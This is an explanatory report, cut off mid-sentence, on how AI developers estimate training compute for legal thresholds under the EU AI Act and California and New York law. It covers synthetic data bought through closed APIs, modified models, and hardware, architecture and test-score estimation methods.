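# Estimating the Compute and Cost of Developing an AI Model When They Cannot Be Measured Directly

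## When a developer has to estimate instead of measure

Compute is the amount of calculation a computer does, counted in operations. The usual unit in AI is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Several laws now place extra duties on AI models and companies when the compute that went into a model reaches a set number of operations, called a compute threshold. A developer that does all the calculation on its own machines can usually work out the total from its records. It has to estimate when another company did part of the work or when the work has not been done yet.

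### How training and answering use compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. It reads and writes text in tokens, each often a word or part of a word. In training, a computer runs text through the model to produce a prediction (the forward pass), then works back through the parameters to find how to change each one to improve the prediction (the backward pass). Training compute grows roughly with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters used for each token. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, called the active parameters.

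A model answers a query using only forward passes. It processes the tokens of the request, then writes its reply one token at a time, with a further pass for each. Query compute is the compute a provider uses to answer customers' requests. One answer uses a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but the total rises with volume, and some developers buy billions of tokens of answers to train on. Training data produced by a model is called synthetic data, and the query compute used to generate it is part of the compute used to develop the model trained on it.

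Chip makers quote speed in FLOP/s, operations per second, while the laws count total operations, and the two are easy to confuse. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for the number format they use. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. Some 53,000 of these chips would need the same week to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In practice they would need longer, because real workloads achieve only part of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilisation.

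### Why laws count operations

Regulators want to know how capable a model is and how much harm it could do, but both are hard to establish, especially before the model exists. Heim and Koessler's case for using compute instead starts with scaling laws, the observed pattern that models make smaller prediction errors as their training compute grows. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model is both more useful to people who want to misuse it and more widely relied on, so its failures matter more. Heim and Koessler also note that a developer can estimate compute before training starts, that an outside party such as a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model's design, and that a high threshold leaves small developers alone because compute costs money. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) observe in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute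 Accounting* that policymakers similarly use development cost as a stand-in for capability and risk.

Training compute is a rough proxy for risk, since some models trained with little compute could do serious harm and some trained with a great deal are harmless. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, and by the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, work done after the main training run can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The researcher Sara Hooker has argued that compute thresholds may soon be obsolete for reasons like these. Heim and Koessler answer that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and that evaluations of those models should determine what safeguards they need. A crude measure is good enough for that purpose if it is easy to obtain.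 They say compute is easy to measure, which is true for a company that trains a model from scratch on its own chips, but much less true when part of the computation ran on someone else's.

### The thresholds in force and proposed

The European Union has the lowest threshold now in force for the most capable models. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote, applies to general-purpose models, those able to do a wide range of distinct tasks. It presumes that such a model has "high-impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation" used to train it passes 10^25 FLOP. Cumulative training compute is all the compute that a given rule counts towards making a model. Under the Act, it includes the main training run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further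 training that adapts a model after its main run.

A model above the line counts as one "with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and the Commission can also designate a model below the line. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Act lets the Commission change the line. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

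California set its threshold ten times higher. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law places heavier duties on a "large frontier developer", one whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

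New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California's law almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same thresholds of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and $500 million in revenue. Accounts from before the amendment can be misleading because the first version also had a test of $100 million in compute costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

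In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic (2026) proposed a rule, written mainly for the US federal government, that combines the European compute threshold with a test of company size. It would cover a developer only if its models require "more than 10^25 training FLOP" and it either earns more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic concedes that the FLOP needed to train a dangerous model may fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. Congress has not yet passed such a law, though Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI in early December 2026.

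### Where the developer has no direct figure

All these rules need a number, and there are four common situations in which the developer cannot read that number off its own records.

The hardest case to estimate is a closed API, where the customer pays to use a model on the provider's servers and the provider keeps the model's size, weights and hardware secret. The bill lists the tokens sent, the tokens received and the price, but not the number of operations, which the customer cannot work out without knowing how many parameters the model uses for each token. Developers often buy a model's outputs this way for distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, called the teacher or parent model. This creates a legal problem in Europe, because the European Commission expects developers to count the compute used to generate their synthetic data unless that data is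 publicly accessible.

A developer may also start from a base model that another company made. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers that, under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. To apply that test, the company needs a compute figure for a training run it did not carry out. The guidelines supply basic thresholds for a modifier that cannot be expected to know or estimate that figure, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The American statutes offer no such fallback in their definitions. The compute they count includes "the original training run" as well as the developer's changes to "a preceding foundation model", which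 on a broad reading puts another company's run into the developer's own total.

Data and services bought from contractors are similarly hard to estimate, and the developer has less information about them. Casper and colleagues would generally count what a developer buys or outsources to partners as well as its own work. But a contractor that delivers a million worked examples may have paid people to write them or generated them with a model, and the invoice may not show which. Human writing is expensive but uses no compute, whereas a model can produce the examples for little money using a lot of compute. Until the developer learns how the contractor worked, it can infer very little from the price about how many operations went into the data.

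Even a developer that does everything itself must estimate the compute for a training run that has not happened yet. The Commission asks providers to estimate cumulative training compute before the main run starts, because it reasons that a company has to plan a large run and reserve chips in advance. A provider whose estimate reaches 10^25 should notify the Commission within two weeks, without waiting for training to end. A provider whose estimate falls short should keep tracking its actual and expected compute use, since a longer run or later fine-tuning could push the model past the threshold. California and New York also count planned compute, defining a frontier developer by the computing power that it "has used, or intends to use". By 1 January 2027, the California Department of Technology must review the state's definitions and consider how well a developer can determine before training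 whether the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that determination.

### The case for reasonable estimates

Casper and colleagues propose that where precise information "is not practically attainable", developers should be "permitted (and often expected)" to make reasonable estimates. If a regulator instead left missing figures out of the count, it would reward developers for moving work to places where they cannot see it. If it demanded exact figures, some developers would have no means of supplying them. The words "often expected" are important, since they mean that a developer could not enter zero for its API purchases merely because the provider keeps its model secret.

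When a developer queries a closed system, for example, it can estimate the compute used from two kinds of evidence. The first is contextual knowledge, which for an API would include the number of tokens and whatever is publicly known about the model and the hardware that runs it. The second is the market value of compute. Part of what the developer pays the provider covers the use of chips, so a developer that knows roughly what chip time costs can estimate how much compute the payment could have bought.

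Casper and colleagues compare such estimates to fair value in financial accounting. A company that owns an asset with no quoted price must estimate for its accounts what the asset would fetch in an ordinary sale, using the best market evidence it can find, and disclose its method. The comparison works well for evidence, because an API bill is a firm, auditable sum even when the compute behind it is unknown. It works less well for checking the estimate, because selling an asset eventually reveals a real price, whereas a provider may never publish the size of its model. Casper and colleagues therefore want developers to document their estimates and the reasons for them, and they suggest that regulators publish acceptable methods and margins of error.

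They did not have any particular law in mind, and their principle is not binding. The Commission's guidelines are not binding either, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, and their approach is much the same. Under the guidelines, a provider's notification should give its estimate of the compute and explain how it made the estimate, including any approximations it used "where precise information is not available".

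### A worked case

A hypothetical example shows how to make such an estimate. A developer trains a dense language model and buys synthetic data for it through another company's closed API. It plans to offer the model in the European Union and must say whether the model exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The model sizes and prices are assumptions.

| Input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Developer's own model | Dense, 70 billion parameters |
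| Tokens processed in training, synthetic data included | 20 trillion |
| Tokens sent to the closed API | 2 trillion |
| Tokens received from the closed API | 1 trillion |
| API price for input | $3 per million tokens |
| API price for output | $15 per million tokens |
| Total API bill | $21 million |

The developer knows everything in the table, but not how many parameters the provider's model has, whether that model is dense or a mixture of experts, which chips run it, or what the provider's gross margin is. The gross margin is the share of the $21 million left after the direct cost of the service. The synthetic data is private, so the compute used to generate it belongs in the European count. The developer has to estimate that compute, add it to the estimate for its own training run, and decide whether the sum is greater than 10^25 FLOP.

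## Deciding what has to be counted

Before estimating anything, the developer in the worked case has to decide which operations belong in the total. The AI Act gives little guidance, because Recital 111, part of its explanatory preamble, names the main run, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning only as examples. The most detailed official answer is the annex to the guidelines that the European Commission issued on 18 July 2025. The Commission thinks training methods change too fast for a complete list, so the annex gives a general rule, with examples of compute that counts and compute that doesn't. The rule is that providers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities".

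The Commission may amend or withdraw the guidelines, but it does not appear to have changed them by early December 2026. Its AI Office has issued questions and answers on the rules, which the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* summarises. Those answers interpret the rules and do not replace the annex. Older commentary is more likely to mislead readers, because the Commission changed its position on several points after consulting on a draft in spring 2025. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) compares the two versions.

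### One model, two figures

The Commission uses "training compute" in two senses, so one model can have two correct figures. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider counts only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters for that test, but counts the wider cumulative total for the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

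The first test is easy to apply in the worked case. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, whose compute it puts at 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer's model has 28 times as many parameters and more training tokens, so it is well past 10^23. Everything that follows concerns the cumulative total.

### What goes into the total

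Compute that directly updates the parameters always counts, which covers the forward and backward passes of the main run and of any fine-tuning. The Commission weighs all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, so training with less precise numbers does not lower the total. It also treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main run as part of the same model's lifecycle, so further training after release adds to the existing total.

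A provider must count the forward passes used to generate synthetic data if the public cannot access that data, including the passes for samples it discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, because it could not have picked those 10 without generating the rest.

Generating data can take far more compute than training on it. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, and training on it took about 10^11. Counting only parameter updates would have captured roughly a five-hundredth of the compute. AlphaGo Zero was not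 a general-purpose model, but language-model developers have begun to use similar self-play methods.

The Commission also counts the compute used to produce any weights (a model's learned parameters) that a developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point. It does not explain what to do when two merged models share an ancestor. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on a base model, makes two specialised versions of it at 10^24 each and merges them. The total is 8 × 10^24 if the base is counted once and 1.4 × 10^25 if it is counted for each version, and only the second total crosses the European threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting the shared base once, which seems right, since the developer performed those operations only once. They are more lenient than the Commission about separately trained models combined into a mixture of experts, where they would count only the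 largest component, but they concede that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

### What stays out

The Commission lets providers leave out publicly accessible synthetic data because they may be unable to tell it from other public data. A company that collects text from the web cannot reliably tell which pages were generated by a model, let alone which model.

Compute used for model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) is also not counted, as long as the work is purely diagnostic. If the developer later trains on the red-teaming transcripts, the compute that produced them has contributed to the model, and the exemption no longer seems to apply.

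Compute for exploratory research is not counted when the research improves the model only through what people learned from it. The Commission's examples are research that leads to more efficient training, and failed experiments in generating synthetic data whose results the developer discards. The second example fits oddly with the rule on discarded samples, because a developer that keeps one sample in a hundred counts the whole batch, while one that discards the whole batch as a failed experiment counts none of it. The research exemption is also large. Denain and Wu, writing for the research group Epoch AI, describe the final run as the last step in a long and expensive process that includes experiments at various scales and models the company never releases. A figure that follows the Commission's rules can therefore be correct and still cover only a modest part of the compute a company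 used to develop its model.

The exclusion most open to dispute is the training compute of parent models, the stronger models from which a developer distils. Epoch AI argues that compute metrics miss something important because a strong teacher can help a student model gain more capability from each FLOP of its own training. That is a good reason to doubt that two models with the same total are equally capable. But adding the parent's training compute would make the total nearly useless as a filter. If the parent took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, a customer that bought a few thousand tokens from it would cross the threshold at once. A regulator could assign each customer a share of the parent's compute, but Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to measure how much of a helper model's training compute contributes to better training data for another model.

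The Commission treats auxiliary models the same way. These include reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and value functions, which predict how well an attempt will turn out. The Commission exempts the compute used to train them but does not mention the forward passes they make while helping to train the main model. Those passes would seem to count under the general rule, and Erben and colleagues would count them too. In some cases the amount is trivial. In their example, Tülu 405B, an openly documented model, was tuned on pairs of better and worse answers. That step, including the reference model's forward passes, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 4 × 10^25 for the original model.

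Developers often save memory by recalculating intermediate results instead of storing them. The Commission does not count this recomputation, so a developer that starts from chip records may have to subtract it.

### Data that another company's servers generated

The Commission's rule on synthetic data covers the forward passes that generated it and sets no condition on whose chips ran them. The guidelines also treat development on the provider's behalf as part of the model's lifecycle. A developer that buys data through a closed API therefore cannot exclude the compute on the grounds that it ran on someone else's servers. The exclusion of parent models still applies, so the developer counts the forward passes run for its requests but not the training of the model behind the API.

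The annex gives no instructions for this situation. It describes two ways of estimating compute, and both require facts that an API customer lacks. One uses the number of chips, their running time, their peak speed and their utilisation, and the other uses the number of operations in each pass through the model. Erben and colleagues had noted that measurement from hardware reaches its limits when a developer must account for closed models behind an API. The Commission allows providers to use any method, so the customer may devise its own, but it has no official example to follow.

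Smaller questions are open too. The tokens sent should count along with the tokens received, but providers sometimes store the results of processing a prompt that a customer sends repeatedly, and the bill then includes tokens that required little new computation. The Commission also does not explain how to treat a dataset used for several models. The cautious reading is that the full amount counts toward each model, because each one benefited from all of it. The Commission does not define "publicly accessible" either. A dataset that anyone can download clearly qualifies, but one that researchers can obtain only with permission may not.

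### Whether developers can trace the compute at all

Before the Commission finished its text, Microsoft asked for the rule on synthetic data to be removed, in an unsigned three-page paper titled *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent the paper to the German economy ministry on 23 June 2025, according to the company's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft argued that an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training mixture, and that it is "technically infeasible" to isolate the compute used to generate the portions that do.

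The final rule avoids part of this problem by counting discarded samples, so a developer does not have to work out which outputs ended up in the final mixture. The developer needs only a record of what it generated, which is much easier to keep. Microsoft's objection is stronger where records are poor. A large company may have built up a pool of data over several years, with different teams using different models for different purposes, and a contractor may not disclose how it produced the data it delivered.

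Erben and colleagues, who had no product to defend, also leaned towards leaving out most synthetic data. They compared it to human writing, which a developer can easily reuse in another training run, and noted that it is hard to audit a dataset for machine-written text or to guess which model wrote it. But they acknowledged that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. That made Microsoft's request hard to grant through guidelines, because the Commission would have been interpreting the Act against its own preamble.

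The best reply to the practical objection is that the developer only has to estimate. The Commission asks for a figure that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%, with the assumptions written down. Casper and colleagues also argue for reasonable estimates. In its own paper, Microsoft asked the Commission to confirm that companies may rely on "robust estimation methods" for training compute, and it is not obvious why such methods would work for a training run but not for the data that went into it.

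This reply is convincing when synthetic data makes up a small part of the total. If the main run took 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the data took at most 10^23, a poor estimate of the data hardly changes the total. The reply is less convincing when the bought data accounts for much of the total and the developer can only estimate its compute within a wide range. The developer can still give the regulator a documented range, which is more informative than a figure that omits the data.

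### Starting from someone else's model

When a developer modifies another company's general-purpose model, the European Commission considers whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute only as an indicator of such a change. The threshold is relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would catch light changes to large models and miss heavy changes to small ones.

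The modifier often does not know the original figure. Microsoft's paper pointed out that, under the draft code of practice for the Act, providers would disclose their training compute to the authorities and not to the companies that build on their models. For a modifier that neither knows the figure nor can estimate it, the Commission's fallback is a third of the relevant threshold:

| Original model | Line for the modification when the original's compute is unknown |
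|---|---|
| General-purpose, with systemic risk | A third of 10^25, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| General-purpose, without systemic risk | A third of 10^23, about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A company that modifies a model benefits from estimating the original model's training compute if it can. If an original model without systemic risk took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the ordinary threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 90 times the fallback threshold. A company that used 10^23 FLOP on its changes would become a provider under the fallback but would be far below the ordinary threshold. The fallback is open only to a company that cannot make an estimate, so a modifier that can work out a rough figure from the model's published size and training data should use it.

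According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document its changes and the new training data, not the entire model. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider must notify the Commission. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion for becoming a provider at present and describes it as mainly forward-looking. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's API, the Commission decides case by case which of them made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

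The guidelines don't make clear whether a company that becomes a provider by modifying a model below the systemic-risk threshold must count the compute used to train the original. Suppose the company above spends 4 × 10^24 FLOP changing the model that took 9 × 10^24. That is more than a third of the original compute, so the company becomes the provider. If it must also count the original compute, its total is 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model crosses the threshold although neither company spent that much. Microsoft's paper had asked the Commission to drop this kind of addition from the draft. In the final guidelines, the section on modifiers expressly covers only originals that already had systemic risk, but the annex includes the compute behind pre-existing weights regardless of who trained them. A company in this position would be wise to ask the AI Office before relying on the lower figure.

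### How other proposals draw the line

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by large AI companies, set out its own rules before the Commission did, in a 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Casper and colleagues compared the existing approaches when they put forward their principles, but they worked from an earlier draft of the Commission's rules. The comparison below therefore uses the final text.

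| Question | European Commission, final guidelines | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the count start? | With all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities | With the operations that trained the final model | With the developer's own work and, in general, what it buys or outsources |
| Synthetic data bought through a closed API | Count it unless the data is publicly accessible, with discarded samples | No rule | Count it, as a purchase |
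| Safety work | Leave out purely diagnostic evaluations and red-teaming | No rule | Avoid rules that discourage risk mitigation |
| Figures that are missing or rough | Any method, within a 30% margin in the provider's best judgement | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | Reasonable estimates, with the reasons on record |

The Forum and the Commission both weigh all operations equally and leave out recomputation. They differ most on discarded work. The Forum would omit discarded branches of a model because nothing from them goes explicitly into the final version. Applied to data, the same reasoning would omit the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, but the Commission counts them because the selection depended on them. The Forum counts several models as one only if the developer has trained them together at least in part, whereas the Commission includes the compute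 behind merged weights without that condition. The Forum would have a developer report only the best of several variants of a base model in a given period, such as six months, while the Commission treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The Forum has no rule on synthetic data or distillation, which is the largest gap for this report's purposes. A developer that followed only the Forum's brief would not know whether to count the compute behind its API purchases. Casper and colleagues would count it, as would the Commission, but the Commission's final text explicitly excludes the compute used to train the API's model.

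### The worked case under the European rules

The developer counts its own training run on all 20 trillion tokens, because every one of those passes updates the model's parameters. It also counts the API's forward passes on all 3 trillion tokens, the 2 trillion it sent and the 1 trillion it received. It would still count all 3 trillion if it rejected most of the answers and trained on only 300 billion tokens of them.

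The answers that the developer kept add to the total twice, once when the provider's servers generated them and again when the developer trained on them. This is not double counting, because the two steps involve different operations. The total excludes the training of the API's model, however large that model was, as well as the developer's purely diagnostic evaluations and any pilot experiments that informed its staff but supplied neither data nor weights. The one-third rule does not apply, because the developer trained its own parameters from scratch and bought only text.

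If it had published the synthetic dataset, the compute used to generate the 3 trillion tokens would apparently not count toward the total, even though the model would be the same. Whether to count that compute would also be less clear under California's law, whose definition does not mention generating synthetic data.

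## Estimating a training run from hardware, model size or test scores

The developer in the worked case has full records of its own training run, so it can estimate that half of the total well. A regulator, or a company that modifies someone else's model, has to work from what the original developer published. Either can use the two methods in the European Commission's annex. The hardware method starts from chip time, and the architecture method starts from the model's size and training data. If neither the hardware nor the model's size is public, an outsider can still estimate the model's compute by comparing its test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

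Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) describes the hardware and architecture methods, building on earlier work by OpenAI. Its formulas still hold, but its utilisation figures come from runs of that time, and reported utilisation is lower for many recent runs.

### Counting chip time

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

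The European Commission works an example with an image generator called Model B. The model card gives 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, a chip-hour being one AI chip used for one hour. The Commission takes a peak speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation. Multiplying 200,000 by 3,600 seconds, 3 × 10^14 and 0.5 gives about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. The 50% is a guess, and at any utilisation below about 46%, Model B would fall under 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model.

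### Where the peak speed comes from

A chip's peak speed is its number of processors, times the operations each performs per clock tick, times the number of ticks per second. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, calculates this for the company's H100 chip. The H100 has 132 processors, each capable of 4,096 operations per tick, and the circuits that multiply matrices run at up to 1.83 billion ticks per second. The product is 989 trillion FLOP/s, which matches the data sheet. The rest of the chip can run at 1.98 billion ticks per second, but using that figure would overstate the peak by 8%.

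The peak also depends on the number format, or how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit numbers. Halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed, so the same chip reaches 1,978 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so at the same utilisation an hour of 8-bit training adds twice as much compute to the total as an hour of 16-bit training. Not knowing the format can therefore by itself make an outsider's estimate wrong by a factor of two.

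Many runs mix number formats, and a simple average of the peaks is too high because the chip spends more time on the slower operations. Pedersen and colleagues therefore weight each format's peak by the time spent on its operations. If half the operations on an H100 use 16 bits and half use 8, the effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP/s, while a simple average would give 1,484 trillion. If training shares chips with other work in a different format and the logs do not separate the two, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the shortest format, which errs on the high side.

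Some data sheets also list a second, doubled peak that applies only to models in which half the parameters are zero. The lower "dense" figure is the right one for an ordinary training run. The peak must be the same one the developer used to calculate utilisation. The AI company Reflection AI trained its Beam model on Nvidia's GB300 chips, and its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) calculates utilisation against a peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. Combining that utilisation with the earlier GB200's published peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s would give a total 11% too high.

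### How busy the chips are

Chips run below their peak speed because they wait for data from memory, for results from other chips and for calculations that have to happen in order. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method notes for its database of AI models, gives a typical utilisation of 30–50% for large training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that developers aim for more than 40%.

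Utilisation measured on real clusters is often lower. Pedersen and colleagues examined 608 training jobs on a commercial cluster in August and September 2025, each using between 8 and 5,888 H100s. Utilisation averaged 25% and varied widely between jobs. An earlier review of several large internal clusters found about 20%, while the reviewers considered 35–50% healthy. Reflection AI's main training run for Beam reached 21% when it was going smoothly and averaged 18% including the slow periods after restarts.

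Mixture-of-experts models such as Beam tend to have lower utilisation than dense ones. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that a developer needs enough chips to hold all the parameters in memory, but each token uses only some of those parameters, so each chip does less calculation between exchanges of data with the others. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that average utilisation in small models fell from 35.7% to 22.0% as E, its measure of how many experts a model has, rose from 1 to 32. Long sequences also lower utilisation. When Reflection AI continued Beam's training, median utilisation was 13.7% on sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% on sequences of 512,000 tokens.

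Applying the usual 30–50% to Beam's main run would therefore overestimate its compute by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8. For a large mixture-of-experts model, 20% is a more sensible starting point.

Lost time needs its own adjustment. Beam's main run lasted 21.9 days on 6,144 chips, but the job had to recover from interruptions 103 times, and the company used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of those days. Only 77% of the time went into steps that the final model kept, a share that engineers call goodput. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) divides a model's compute by utilisation and goodput to find how much hardware a run will need, and an estimator who starts from the hardware multiplies by both:

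6,144 chips × 21.9 days × 2,250 trillion FLOP/s × 18% × 77% ≈ 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP

Without the adjustment for goodput, the estimate would be 4.7 × 10^24, or 30% higher. The Commission's annex does not mention training steps lost in a crash. Leaving them out of the estimate seems reasonable, because they did not contribute to the final parameters.

### Counting operations from the model's size

The architecture method needs only the number of parameters the model uses for each token and the number of tokens it processed in training:

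C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass takes two, because the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how changes in each layer's parameters and inputs would affect the error. The preceding layer uses the result for the inputs in its own calculations. The calculations for the parameters and for the inputs each take about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes four operations per parameter. Updating the parameters adds almost nothing, because the computer does it once for a large batch of tokens.

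The Commission applies this formula to Model A, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. The result is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, a little below the 10^23 threshold.

The architecture formula is also useful for checking a hardware estimate. The Commission's Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that used 370,000 H100-hours, or about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed 50% utilisation. By the formula, a model of that size would need to process about 110 trillion tokens to use that much compute, but no other language model on the Commission's list trained on more than 36 trillion. Either the chips were much less busy than the Commission assumed, or the hours included something besides ordinary training.

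Mistakes with this method usually come from using the wrong P or the wrong D. For a mixture-of-experts model, P is the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. Beam has 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, and it trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10^25, more than seven times the threshold. D counts a token each time the model trains on it. Beam's training data had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, and the model trained on many of them more than once, so an estimate from the size of the dataset would be 42% too low.

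Software can also miscount operations. Pedersen and colleagues found a mixture-of-experts job on 288 chips that reported 54% utilisation and looked like one of the most efficient on its clusters, but counters built into the chips measured 26%. The training software had roughly tripled the count of operations by assuming that the experts worked on the full width of the model's internal data, when the design first compressed that data to a quarter of its width. Epoch AI notes that some authors count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation. Chip makers count them as two, so such figures need doubling.

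For Beam, the architecture estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 and the hardware estimate of 3.6 × 10^24 differ by only 8%, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Reflection AI, like most developers, calculated utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by six operations per active parameter and dividing by the peak speed. Multiplying that utilisation by the peak speed and the running time therefore largely reproduces the architecture estimate. The match shows that the chip, time and token figures are consistent with each other, but an error in the parameter count would affect both estimates equally.

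A developer that wants an independent check can use the chips' counters. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the share of clock ticks in which the matrix circuits were busy by the ratio of the actual clock speed to its maximum. Across the 608 jobs, the result averaged 25.0%, compared with 25.1% from the software, though the two differed by about six percentage points on a typical job. The counters also include recomputation, which the developer would have to subtract to get the European total.

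### Long sequences

The 6 × P × D formula leaves out part of the work. To process a token, a language model compares it with the other tokens in the sequence, a step called attention, and the work this takes grows with the length of the sequence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a fuller formula for the operations per token:

6P + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token inside a layer. For each token, every layer needs about two operations per unit of width to compare it with each other token in the sequence, and two more to combine the results. That makes four in the forward pass and twelve in the forward and backward passes together.

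The extra term is often small. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on sequences of about 8,000 tokens, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count, about 6% more. Some designs reduce the term further. Beam compares each token with a window of only 512 others in five of every six attention layers, and Reflection AI estimates that attention added about 2% to the main run. The extra compute depends on how many earlier tokens each token is compared with, so packing short documents into one long sequence adds little compute if tokens are not compared across documents.

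The simple formula becomes unreliable when a model trains mainly on very long sequences, and the Commission's test for when to use it doesn't exclude these cases. Under a footnote in the annex, a model is large enough if it has many more parameters than a twelfth of the number of tokens in its input. Even a model with a billion parameters passes that test on an input of a million tokens. Attention's share of the computation depends on how the sequence length compares with the model's width, so the test would make more sense if it used width instead of parameters.

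### Reading compute off test scores

When a developer publishes neither the hardware nor the model's size, Epoch AI estimates training compute from test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. For each of many tests, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. It then uses the curves to find the amount of compute that would normally produce the scores of the model with unknown compute. To check the result, it leaves out some scores and sees whether the estimates still hold. It combines the estimate with whatever else it knows, such as how many chips the company owns.

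An invented curve shows how this works. Suppose that models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 50% on some test, and that the fitted curve is

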